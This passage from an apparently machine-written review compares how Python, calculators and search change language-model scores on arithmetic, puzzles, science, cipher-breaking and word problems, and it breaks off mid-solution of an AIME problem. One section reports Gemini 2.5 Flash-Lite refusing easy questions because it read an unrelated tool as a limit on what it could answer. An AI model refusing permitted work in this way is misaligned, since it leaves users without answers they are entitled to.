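Codex is now several generations old. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test that included GPT-5. It generates each problem at random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen that exact problem before, and it checks the answers with a program. Its 44 tasks are divided into an easy suite of arithmetic and list operations, a medium suite of number sequences, and a hard suite of puzzles and search problems.

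The researchers tested nine models with no tools, with a calculator, with Python and its standard libraries, with web search, and with all three tools together. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Suite | No tools (%) | Calculator (%) | Python (%) | Web search (%) | All tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.4 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Medium | 61.6 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Hard | 50.3 | 58.4 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 71.8 |

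Python added 7.4, 14.8 and 16.9 points on the three suites, while web search never added much more than half a point. A program had just generated the problems, so no web page contained the answers. The Python gain is therefore much better evidence of the effect of computation than the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where developers tested code and search together.

The results for single tasks suggest what kind of work the model offloads:

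| Task for GPT-5 | No tools (%) | Calculator (%) | Python (%) | Gain from Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number in a list | 94.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| Sum | 91.2 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7.6 |
| Median | 88.6 | 89.2 | 96.8 | 8.2 |
| Sorting | 87.2 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 9.2 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 78.4 | 78.8 | 92.6 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication | 82.4 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 15.4 |
| Division | 78.6 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 16.6 |
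| Prime sequences | 62.4 | 68.2 | 82.4 | 20.0 |
| Algebraic sequences | 52.8 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 21.8 |
| Geometric sequences | 54.2 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 22.6 |
| Complex patterns | 48.6 | 54.2 | 72.8 | 24.2 |
| Fibonacci sequences | 58.4 | 72.6 | 84.2 | 25.8 |

A calculator helps as much as Python on multiplication and division. It adds less than a point on sorting and medians, which are hard because the model has to carry out a procedure over a whole list. Fibonacci sequences fall in between because each new term is a simple addition, but the model has to do many of them in order.

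The largest gains were on puzzles in the hard suite. Python added 44.2 points on both the Tower of Hanoi and N-Queens (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another), and 54.9 on Sudoku. A solver often has to guess, follow the consequences and undo the guess if it fails. In one Sudoku transcript, a small Qwen3 model filled 28 of the 45 empty cells correctly before it reached a contradiction. It then couldn't identify which later entries depended on its guess, whereas a program can restore the exact grid from before the guess.

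Models can search for a solution in text, without running code, when there is little to keep track of. GPT-5 solved a logic problem with 52 conditions by trying out assignments step by step, but it had to keep track of only 12 true-or-false values.

The figures for single tasks may be useful for ranking kinds of task, but the exact size of any one gain is uncertain. Web search raised GPT-5's score by exactly 0.2 points on all 33 tasks listed for the easy and medium suites, which separate test runs would almost never produce. Python added at least 20 points on each of the five medium tasks but only 14.8 on the suite as a whole, which is lower than any weighted average of the five could be.

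The runs with Python alone are a more reliable measure of what code adds than the runs with all tools. On the easy suite, the calculator, Python and web search separately raised the score of GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, by 4.1, 13.5 and 0.3 points. Together they raised it by 37.9 points. Srivastava and colleagues also report that more reasoning raised the same model's score on this suite from 52% to 96%. If the runs with all tools allowed more reasoning than the others, that could explain much of the combined gain.

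### Science problems

Science questions usually need more than calculation. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 multi-step tasks, many with diagrams or other images. In the tool condition, models worked in a ReAct loop with Python, scientific databases and functions relevant to the task, drawn from a collection of 1,780. Solving a task required getting every part of the answer right. GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the tasks without tools and 41.3% with them.

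| Science | GPT-5 without tools (%) | GPT-5 with tools (%) | Gain (points) | Average gain, all models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.6 | 46.3 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Chemistry | 35.0 | 43.8 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Materials science | 25.0 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Life sciences | 15.6 | 32.3 | 16.7 | 8.4 |

The samples for two of the sciences are very small. GPT-5's percentages in the life sciences come from solving 5 of 32 tasks without tools and 10 of 31 with them. In materials science, it solved 9 of 36 without tools and 10 of 35 with them. The average over all 19 models is less noisy, and there the largest gain from tools is also in the life sciences.

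That ranking probably depends more on access to information than on arithmetic. Shen and colleagues found that many life-science tasks need database queries as well as specialised calculations. A ready-made chemistry function also contains expert knowledge that a model with plain Python would have to supply itself. The 9-point gain therefore comes from a scientific toolkit, and the share from running code could be much smaller.

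The choice of tasks probably widened the gap too. Shen and colleagues started with about 5,000 candidates and dropped those that four leading models, including GPT-5, answered correctly more than half the time on average. This removed many questions that models could already answer without tools. They then kept only tasks that the tools could solve.

### Breaking ciphers

Cryptography depends heavily on exact calculation. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1 on 15 puzzles that require breaking a cipher to recover a hidden string. Each model tried each puzzle three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 405 runs.

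When the models could only read the files and reason, they succeeded in 5.2% of runs. With Python and its standard library, they succeeded in 43.0%, a gain of 37.8 points. When they could also go online and install any software, they succeeded in 39.3%.

The extra software helped on some puzzles, but the models also lost time to failed installations, and on average the two effects roughly cancelled out. On one puzzle, success rose from 11% to 89% because the models found a library function that returns the next prime number. With open access, the models solved 10 of the 15 puzzles at least once, compared with 9 using plain Python.

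The gain from plain Python depended heavily on the type of cipher:

| Type of puzzle | Number of puzzles | Gain from Python (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Homemade cipher | 1 | 100.0 |
| RSA | 7 | 57.1 |
| Lattice problems | 2 | 38.9 |
| Classical ciphers | 2 | −5.6 |
| Stream ciphers and hashes | 3 | 0.0 |

RSA encryption relies on arithmetic with numbers that are often hundreds of digits long. The models never solved an RSA puzzle in text, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Classical ciphers replace letters by simple rules, and a model can often break them by spotting patterns in the language. The loss on those puzzles was one run out of 18. No model solved a stream-cipher or hash puzzle in any condition, so Python didn't help where the models apparently had no workable method.

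The 37.8-point gain is probably near the high end for security questions. Iordache concentrated on puzzles where tools seemed likely to help, and all three models were built for speed. Each run was limited to 300 seconds, and between 29% and 49% of the text-only runs timed out, depending on the model. Some of those might have succeeded with more time, although long RSA calculations would still be very hard in text.

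### Answers too long to write out

Some questions have a simple method but a very long answer. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move, so the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks would take about 12.6 million tokens.

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tests whether tools change the results on this puzzle and three others. Researchers at Apple had used all four to question how well models reason. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces have to swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

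Song and colleagues ran each puzzle five times at six sizes, from 3 to 13 disks, pairs or blocks. In the Python condition, the model wrote a program whose output counted as the answer, so the model never had to write out the moves. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded at each size.

| Puzzle | Text only, sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 (successes out of 5) | With Python, same sizes (successes out of 5) |
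|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Blocks World | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| River Crossing | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Checker Jumping | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When a model can run Python, its success depends on whether it can write the program, not on the size of the puzzle, because a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with three disks can usually solve it with thirteen. All four models in the study wrote a working program for this puzzle, a standard beginner's exercise. On Blocks World, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, succeeded in only one of five attempts at each size.

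Answer length explains only some of the failures when models answer in text. The Tower of Hanoi with thirteen disks takes 8,191 moves, or about 98,000 tokens, which is more than any of the four models could write in one reply. But nine disks take only 511 moves, or about 6,100 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 failed all five attempts with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

Song and colleagues also tested the models without an interpreter but let them write part of the answer, save notes on the state of the puzzle, and continue for up to five replies. DeepSeek-R1 still failed every time with nine disks, so it was probably making mistakes along the way. On Blocks World, the extra replies raised DeepSeek-R1's successes from none to 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 at sizes 7, 9 and 11. When the models wrote code and then simulated it themselves, none succeeded with more than seven disks.

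The BeyondBench results also suggest that answer length is only part of the problem. Srivastava and colleagues leave out puzzles whose answers would exceed a model's output limit, and Python still added 44.2 points on the Tower of Hanoi.

The River Crossing and Checker Jumping results are weaker evidence. A boat that holds three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the River Crossing rules. If Song and colleagues used that boat for the larger sizes, those puzzles have no solution, and the four successes out of five must come from faulty answer checking. Checker Jumping with three pieces on each side takes only 15 moves, which a short search program can find. Yet no model ever solved it, even with Python, so the prompt or the answer checking may be at fault.

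### A calculator that GPT-5 hardly used

The gain can disappear when arithmetic is only a small part of a task. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models on tedious jobs on simulated websites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. For 215 tasks that involve calculation, they told the models where to find a calculator page.

| Model | Without calculator (%) | With calculator (%) | Calculator uses |
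|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 118 |

GPT-5's score fell by 2.8 points, or about six tasks, but it used the calculator only twice, so the calculator can't explain the whole drop. The drop probably reflects normal variation between runs, or possibly the extra instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 used the calculator far more often without any benefit. Miyai and colleagues noticed that models often used the calculator for sums simple enough to do without it.

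GPT-5 made few arithmetic errors. In one task it averaged product prices across more than 100 categories and was off only in the second decimal place. More of its failures came from miscounting posts, not sorting a list, or answering before it had looked at every page. A calculator wouldn't help with these mistakes, but a program that read the pages directly might prevent some of them.

The calculator's design may also have discouraged its use. It was a web page with buttons, so the model had to leave its work, operate the page and come back. Models might more often use a Python tool that takes a whole expression in one call.

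### Whether the gain from basic arithmetic is shrinking

The gain from code execution is probably shrinking for the arithmetic in ordinary questions. In 2022, Codex's score on word problems fell by almost two thirds when the problems included a single seven-digit number. By 2025, GPT-5 made few calculation errors on the web tasks, and a calculator did not improve its score. The two results come from very different tests, so they don't show how fast the gain is shrinking.

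Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that all the leading models they tested became significantly less accurate at adding two whole numbers as the numbers got longer. Lining up the wrong digits and failing to carry correctly together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The alignment mistakes often involved tokenization, which splits a long number into chunks of digits. The chunks of two numbers may not line up column by column. Carrying mistakes looked mostly like independent random slips, as the compounding-error formula assumes, so better models should move the problem to longer numbers without removing it.

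Multiplication is usually harder for language models than addition. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models have particular trouble with the middle digits of a product, but it relies mostly on studies from 2023 and 2024. On BeyondBench, GPT-5 without tools scored 82.4% on multiplication and 91.2% on sums, which left about twice as much room for Python to improve the multiplication score.

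The models in these arithmetic results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes. A strong current model may gain very little from a calculator on a school word problem, but it should still gain a lot on an RSA puzzle, where the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

### Observed gains by type of question

The table below lists the gains from smallest to largest. The rows differ in models, tools and how researchers chose the questions, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little. The 15.4-point lead that Lin and Xu found for their model with Python would put competition mathematics near the middle.

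| Type of question | Tool | Model | Gain (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical ciphers | Python | Three small or fast models | −5.6 (one run) | Iordache |
| Web tasks with some calculation | Calculator page | GPT-5 | −2.8 | Miyai and colleagues |
| Web tasks with some calculation | Calculator page | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | Miyai and colleagues |
| School word problems, small numbers | Python | Codex | 6.4 | Gao and colleagues |
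| Arithmetic and list operations | Python | GPT-5 | 7.4 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Multi-step science problems | Python, databases and science functions | GPT-5 | 9.0 | Shen and colleagues |
| Number sequences | Python | GPT-5 | 14.8 | Srivastava and colleagues |
| School word problems, one large number | Python | Codex | 38.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| Sudoku, N-Queens and Tower of Hanoi | Python | GPT-5 | 44.2 to 54.9 | Srivastava and colleagues |
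| RSA puzzles | Python | Three small or fast models | 57.1 | Iordache |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 13 disks | Python | Four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 100.0 | Song and colleagues |

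## When access to tools lowers the score

Access to a tool can lower a model's score, as Yao and colleagues found on HotpotQA. By 2023 other researchers had found that strong text-only baselines could rival models that used tools. A model can fail before the tool returns anything, because it has to follow the tool-call format, decide whether to make a call, and fill in the right arguments.

### Four versions of one test

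In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the harm done by the tool-call protocol from the benefit of the tool. They used five versions of each of 500 GSM8K word problems: the original and four with extra sentences that sound relevant but don't help. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, 72. An extra sentence might mention that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

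Each model attempted all 2,500 questions in four ways:

- With text only, the model reasons step by step and answers.
- With the tool-call format, the prompt follows the style of a tool-using system, but there is no tool to call.
- With a dummy calculator, the model can make calls, but the harness replaces every result with a placeholder that contains nothing useful.
- With a working calculator, the model gets real results.

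Each version adds one element to the version before it, so the total change splits into three parts:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{calculator}} - \text{acc}_{\text{text}} = \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{protocol}} + \Delta_{\text{execution}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ is the change from text only to the tool-call format, $\Delta_{\text{protocol}}$ is the change from the format to the dummy calculator, and $\Delta_{\text{execution}}$ is the change from the dummy to the working calculator.

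| Model | Text only (%) | Tool-call format (%) | Dummy calculator (%) | Working calculator (%) | Total change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44 | 84.84 | 30.64 | 52.08 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40 | 78.56 | 50.92 | 75.76 | −15.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72 | 86.76 | 48.84 | 76.60 | −14.12 |

For GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the three parts are

$$-3.96 - 37.92 + 27.76 = -14.12$$

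GPT-4.1-mini lost 41.88 points before the real calculator was added, and the calculator restored 27.76 of them. Zhang and colleagues call this loss a "tool-use tax". Their error counts imply that, with the calculator, the model correctly answered 55 questions it had got wrong in text but missed 408 it had got right.

The same experiment on HotpotQA, with tools for searching and reading the supplied passages, produced total losses of only 0.62 to 2.47 points. One wrong intermediate result usually leads to a wrong answer on a word problem, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from memory or from the passages even if a tool call goes badly.

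The three differences always add up to the total change in score, because the two middle scores cancel out. It is harder to establish that each difference measures only its intended effect (format, protocol or execution).

### The extra sentences don't explain the loss

Using a calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score even on the original GSM8K questions, which had no distracting sentences added. In the "Base" column of Zhang and colleagues' results, the model scored 93.2% in text and 75.4% with the calculator, a loss of 17.8 points (−5.0 for format, −40.0 for protocol and +27.2 for execution). This is evidence against their presentation of the result as a weakness of tool use when the input contains distracting text.

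With tool access, its score fell by an average of 13.2 points on the four versions with extra sentences. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original problems than on these versions. The extra sentences mostly lowered scores in the text-only runs, which narrowed the gap between runs with and without tools.

### What the dummy calculator measures

A dummy calculator adds a protocol, but it also breaks a tool that the model has reason to rely on. A model that calls the calculator for 48 / 2 and gets a placeholder back might treat the placeholder as a number, repeat the call or give up. None of this would happen with a working calculator, yet the resulting drop in score counts as an effect of the protocol.

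Let $h$ be the accuracy lost because the dummy misleads the model or leaves it without a result it needs. The protocol's own effect is then $-37.92 + h$, and the benefit of real execution is $27.76 - h$. These sum to −10.16 whatever the value of $h$. If a working calculator adds nothing on problems this easy, $h$ is 27.76 and the protocol lowers accuracy by 10.16 points. As long as execution doesn't lower accuracy on average, the protocol itself lowers GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by between 10.16 and 37.92 points.

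Differences between the prompts could explain part of even the smaller figure. The text-only prompt has the model write out its calculation first. The calculator prompt requires it to use the calculator for all arithmetic, not to "compute in your head", and to give a brief explanation only after the final answer. A model that follows these instructions may do much less reasoning in writing. That would be a drawback of this particular prompt, since a ReAct loop normally has the model write a thought before each call.

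The errors fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 1.45 calls per question, and about half of its wrong answers came from runs with too few successful calculations to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model had answered too early and make it do another calculation. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1% on held-out questions. Adding prompts to reason first in words raised the score to 74.9%, which closed about three quarters of the gap to text-only reasoning. The same changes closed only about 5% of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, so missing reasoning may not be its main problem.

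*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that comparisons between models were more sensitive to prompt wording when the models had tools than when they reasoned without them. A result from a single tool prompt is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tool calls themselves.

Another test used a calculator that returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, whatever calculation the model requested. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24%, below its text-only score. The test has a flaw much like the dummy's, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model is bad at using results. If the model asks for 48 / 2 as a first step and gets 72, it may add April's 48 clips and answer 120.

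### Capability overlap

If the calculator does useful work, why doesn't it make up for the protocol? Zhang and colleagues suggest that it mostly solves problems the model could already solve. They count a question as rescued if the model gets it right with the working calculator and wrong with the dummy, then check how many of the rescued questions it also solved in text:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{rescued questions also solved in text}}{\text{rescued questions}}$$

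GPT-4.1-mini had solved 744 of its 780 rescued questions (95.4%) in text. By this measure, only 36 needed the calculator.

The figure is less striking than it looks because GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of all the questions in text, so 780 questions picked at random would have an overlap of about 91%. A high overlap on an easy test is weak evidence of which questions the tool helps with. The HotpotQA result is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini had solved only 32 of the 57 rescued questions in text (56.1%), compared with 87.1% of all HotpotQA questions, so the tools there helped mainly on questions that were hard for the model.

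Still, on word problems, a calculator can only slightly raise the score of a model that already gets above 90% in text, while anything that disturbs the model's reasoning could lower it a lot. The overlap would presumably be much lower with large numbers, as in GSM-Hard.

### Losses without a tool call

A tool can lower the score on questions where the model never calls it. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and asked each with and without a related tool that couldn't answer it. For example, they asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather while offering a tool that looks up current conditions in a city.

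Across six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The models varied enormously:

| Model | No tool (%) | Unneeded tool on offer (%) | Questions with a call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

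Even if every call by Flash-Lite led to a wrong answer, calls could account for at most 7.8 points of its 76-point drop in accuracy. Its accuracy on the questions without a call must therefore have fallen by at least 74 points. This change is $d_0$ in the formula for tool gain.

Flash-Lite seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score from 23.4% to 64.4%, but across the models the instruction also discouraged some necessary tool calls.

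A Python interpreter may cause much less of this, because it isn't tied to a subject and so gives a model less reason to think that a question about planets is out of bounds. Paturi and colleagues didn't test one. In the closest case they tested, models had a tool for definite integrals, whose answers are numbers, but were asked about indefinite integrals, whose answers are formulas. Half the models scored roughly 37% or less on those questions.

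### Choosing between code and text

Most harnesses let the model decide when to run code. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well six models make that choice on 14 tasks that a program can solve.

GPT-4o multiplied short numbers in text and long numbers with code, and it got both right. It made mistakes on numbers of intermediate length, when it kept working in text even though the products were slightly too hard to do that way. The smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, switched to code sooner and got every product right.

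The table compares GPT-4o's success when the prompt required text, when it required code, and when the model could choose between them using OpenAI's Code Interpreter.

| Task | Text (%) | Code (%) | Model's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number multiplication | 38 | 100 | 84 |
| Path planning for a robot | 44 | 71 | 54 |
| Working out dates | 88 | 64 | 76 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 | 82 |
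| Rearranging blocks | 52 | 40 | 42 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 18 |

A model that chooses poorly between code and text can still score higher with tools than without them. On multiplication, GPT-4o scored 46 points higher with Code Interpreter than with text, and would have gained another 16 if it had always used code. On dates, it scored 12 points lower with Code Interpreter than with text.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons why code can do worse. Some programs are hard to write, such as those for planning tasks with many constraints. Code may also restrict the model's reasoning on questions that depend on ordinary language and common sense. Tong and colleagues found almost no difference between prose and simulated code, but their tasks were purely algorithmic.

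An interpreter also can't help much if the model doesn't use it to search for the answer. In the Game of 24, the player has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals 24, and a short program can try every combination. But when the prompt demanded code, GPT-4o often wrote a program that checked a few guesses, much as it would have done in prose. With Code Interpreter and an added instruction to use code, it reached 63%, so how the harness presents the tool can matter as much as the tool itself.

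GPT-4o did better overall when it answered in both code and text and then merged the answers. Averaged over the tasks, this method reached 88.2% of the best score on each, compared with 79.9% for text alone and 80.3% for code alone. But it needs three model calls, which may explain part of the improvement.

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did better with code than with text on four of the five tasks Chen and colleagues gave it. This suggests that code is less likely to lower a stronger model's score, though five tasks is a small sample.

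### Overuse on easy questions

Models can also run code when they don't need it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) asked each model every GSM8K test question eight times without tools. They called a question simple for a model if it answered correctly at least four times, and complex otherwise. They then let each model decide whether to use Python.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell 11.49 points on simple questions, from 97.97% to 86.48%, but rose from 11.91% to 62.86% on complex ones. The last column below combines the two groups, weighted by size.

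| Model | Simple, no tools (%) | Simple, Python (%) | Complex, no tools (%) | Complex, Python (%) | Change on all questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.28 | 95.01 | 11.22 | 17.03 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.97 | 86.48 | 11.91 | 62.86 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.29 | 94.18 | 9.01 | 20.06 | −4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.98 | 72.84 | 23.38 | 68.54 | +33.3 |

Gemini's overall loss is only 2.2 points, because large gains on 196 complex questions offset most of the losses on 1,123 simple ones.

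Sorting questions by their text-only scores also exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on every question and the tool has no effect. By luck alone, the simple group would average about 61% over eight text-only attempts and 50% over eight attempts with the tool, while the complex group would rise from about 31% to 50%. Gemini was right on its simple questions 98% of the time, so luck probably explains little of its drop on them.

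The text-only scores are more worrying. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only about 36% of these school problems right without tools, far below Codex's 65.6% in 2022. Gemini answered fewer simple questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A fault in the harness, such as cutting off replies or misreading answers, seems more likely than such poor arithmetic, and it could have affected the Python runs as well. A harness fault also seems the more likely explanation for GPT-5.2's fall from 99.75% to 52.25% on 50 simple AIME problems.

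Zeng and colleagues' training experiment gives somewhat better evidence that unneeded tool calls lower scores. They trained ReTool-32B, a model built to reason with Python, to prefer correct answers with few calls. Its GSM8K score rose from 87.3% to 94.2% as its calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per question. But the training used GSM8K problems, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Qwen3-8B also improved on GSM8K after this training, but its score on the 30 AIME 2024 problems fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

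Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage extra calls because it usually rewards only the final answer. Zeng and colleagues express the choice as a rule: call the tool when

$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{text}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{text}})$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $C$ is the cost, $R$ is the reward for being right and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. If training ignores cost, $\lambda$ is zero and even a tiny expected benefit justifies a call. This explains wasteful calls, but a call that lowers accuracy also requires the model to misjudge $P_{\text{tool}}$ or $P_{\text{text}}$.

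Many extra calls seem merely wasteful. When Zeng and colleagues added a small penalty for each call, a 7-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem and lost only about one point of accuracy. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that on mathematics benchmarks, Python could shorten a model's reasoning but improved its answers only slightly.

Telling models to make fewer tool calls isn't a reliable fix. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such prompts also removed useful calls, which hurt performance disproportionately on hard tasks. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason before acting cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described the calls it would make but didn't produce valid ones. The right correction also depends on the model and the subject. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Qwen3-8B made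 unneeded calls in 38.2% of the arithmetic cases, but some models called tools too often in one subject and too rarely in another.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, included a more recent model, GPT-5.5, and asked it to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. It scored 0.85 without tools, 0.86 when it had to search the web and 0.85 when it could choose. Picking the better of the no-search and forced-search answers to each question in hindsight would have given 0.94.

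That 0.94 overstates what better choices about when to search could achieve. GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs, so taking the better of two runs would raise the score even if searching made no difference. The equal averages suggest that web search helped on some questions and hurt on others, though random variation could explain some of those differences.

### Errors in operating the tools

A model may be right to call a tool and still use it badly. In *AgroTools*, Ye, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about farm images, such as identifying a pest or measuring apples. The models could use 14 specialised tools in a ReAct loop. On the questions they could also attempt without tools, the tools raised the scores of ten models and lowered those of three.

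| Model | No tools (score out of 100) | With tools (score out of 100) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.51 | 62.74 | +38.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.45 | 40.68 | +23.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.62 | 36.18 | +22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.97 | 25.44 | +4.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 6.82 | 0.71 | −6.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 10.62 | 1.61 | −9.0 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 13.88 | 1.86 | −12.0 |

Size doesn't explain the losses, because InternVL3-8B lost 9.0 points while its successor InternVL3.5-8B, with about the same number of parameters, gained 22.6. In a separate test of single steps, the older model chose the right tool 21% of the time and the newer one 85%. Ye and colleagues think the weaker models couldn't handle the long tool instructions and strict output format.

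Models were generally better at choosing a tool than at filling in its arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right tool 92% of the time but gave the right arguments only 47% of the time. Recovering from errors also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had few failed calls but almost never retried them, which may help explain its small gain.

These tools recognise pests, measure fruit and look up farming advice, so a gain of 38 points is little evidence of how much Python would help. The losses are more relevant to code execution, because a model must produce valid calls to use any tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar failure with Python, in which Qwen2.5-7B tried an inefficient and incorrect approach to an AIME problem. It attributes this to the model's lack of training with the tool.

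A capable model can also score lower with tools when it has to plan all the steps itself. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared a single text-only call to DeepSeek-V3.1 with a ReAct loop that used task-specific tools, some of which were themselves calls to a language model. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the single call scored 62%, while the loop scored 32% and cost nearly seven times as much.

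When the researchers fixed the order of the steps by hand, the system scored 75% on FinQA. The tools could therefore help, and most of the loss probably came from letting the model decide what to do next in the loop. On date questions, the same loop raised the score from 52% to 93%, although running code had hurt GPT-4o on similar questions. Whether tools help with a type of question depends heavily on the tools and the harness.

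### Which losses appear in current models

None of these experiments tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. The table lists the most recent evidence on each kind of loss.

| Possible cause of a loss | Evidence of a loss | Evidence against a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call format and protocol | GPT-4.1-mini, −14.1 points with a calculator | No newer model has gone through the four-version test |
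| An unneeded tool on offer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −34.2 points | Grok 4.1 Fast, +0.4 points |
| Poor choice between code and text | GPT-4o, −12 points on dates | o1-preview did better with code on four of five tasks, but Chen and colleagues didn't test its own choices |
| Python on easy word problems | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, −4.3 and −11.5 points, possibly from a faulty harness | Claude Haiku 4.5, +1.9 points, with the same doubt |
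| Web search on familiar subjects | None on average for GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, no change when it could choose |
| Errors in operating specialised tools | Janus-Pro-7B, −12.0 points | GPT-5.4, +38.2 points |

The evidence for a large net loss is therefore strongest for small or older models. Every model with paired scores on Humanity's Last Exam gained from tools. Newer models have probably had much more training in tool calls, so the protocol should lower their scores less. Nobody has measured how much less, and an average gain could easily hide a loss of a few points on easy questions.

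## When a program bypasses the reasoning a question was written to test

A tool can also raise a score by making a question much easier than its writers intended. For example, in the last problem on the first of the two 2025 AIME papers, contestants must count the ordered triples of positive integers $(a, b, c)$, each at most $3^6$, for which $a^3 + b^3 + c^3$ is a multiple of $3^7$, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000.

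### Problem 15 with a script

Since $3^6 = 729$, there are $729^3$, or about 387 million, possible triples. A program could test them all, though plain Python would be slow. A faster program uses the fact that only the remainders of the cubes matter when dividing by $3^7 = 2{,}187$:

```python
from collections import Counter
tally = Counter(a**3 % 2187 for a in range(1, 730))
print(sum(m * n * tally[-(r + s) % 2187]
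          for r, m in tally.items() for s, n in tally.items()))
```

The second line counts how many of the 729 cubes leave each remainder. The rest takes every pair of remainders, finds the third remainder that would make the sum a multiple of 2,187, and adds up the matching triples. The cubes leave only 507 different remainders, so the program checks 257,049 pairs. It prints 885735, and the answer is 735.

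### Problem 15 by hand

LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, a page from an online mathematics course, gives a hand solution that starts by ruling out most triples. The cube of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 27. Any other number has the form $3k \pm 1$, and its cube is one more or one less than a multiple of 9:

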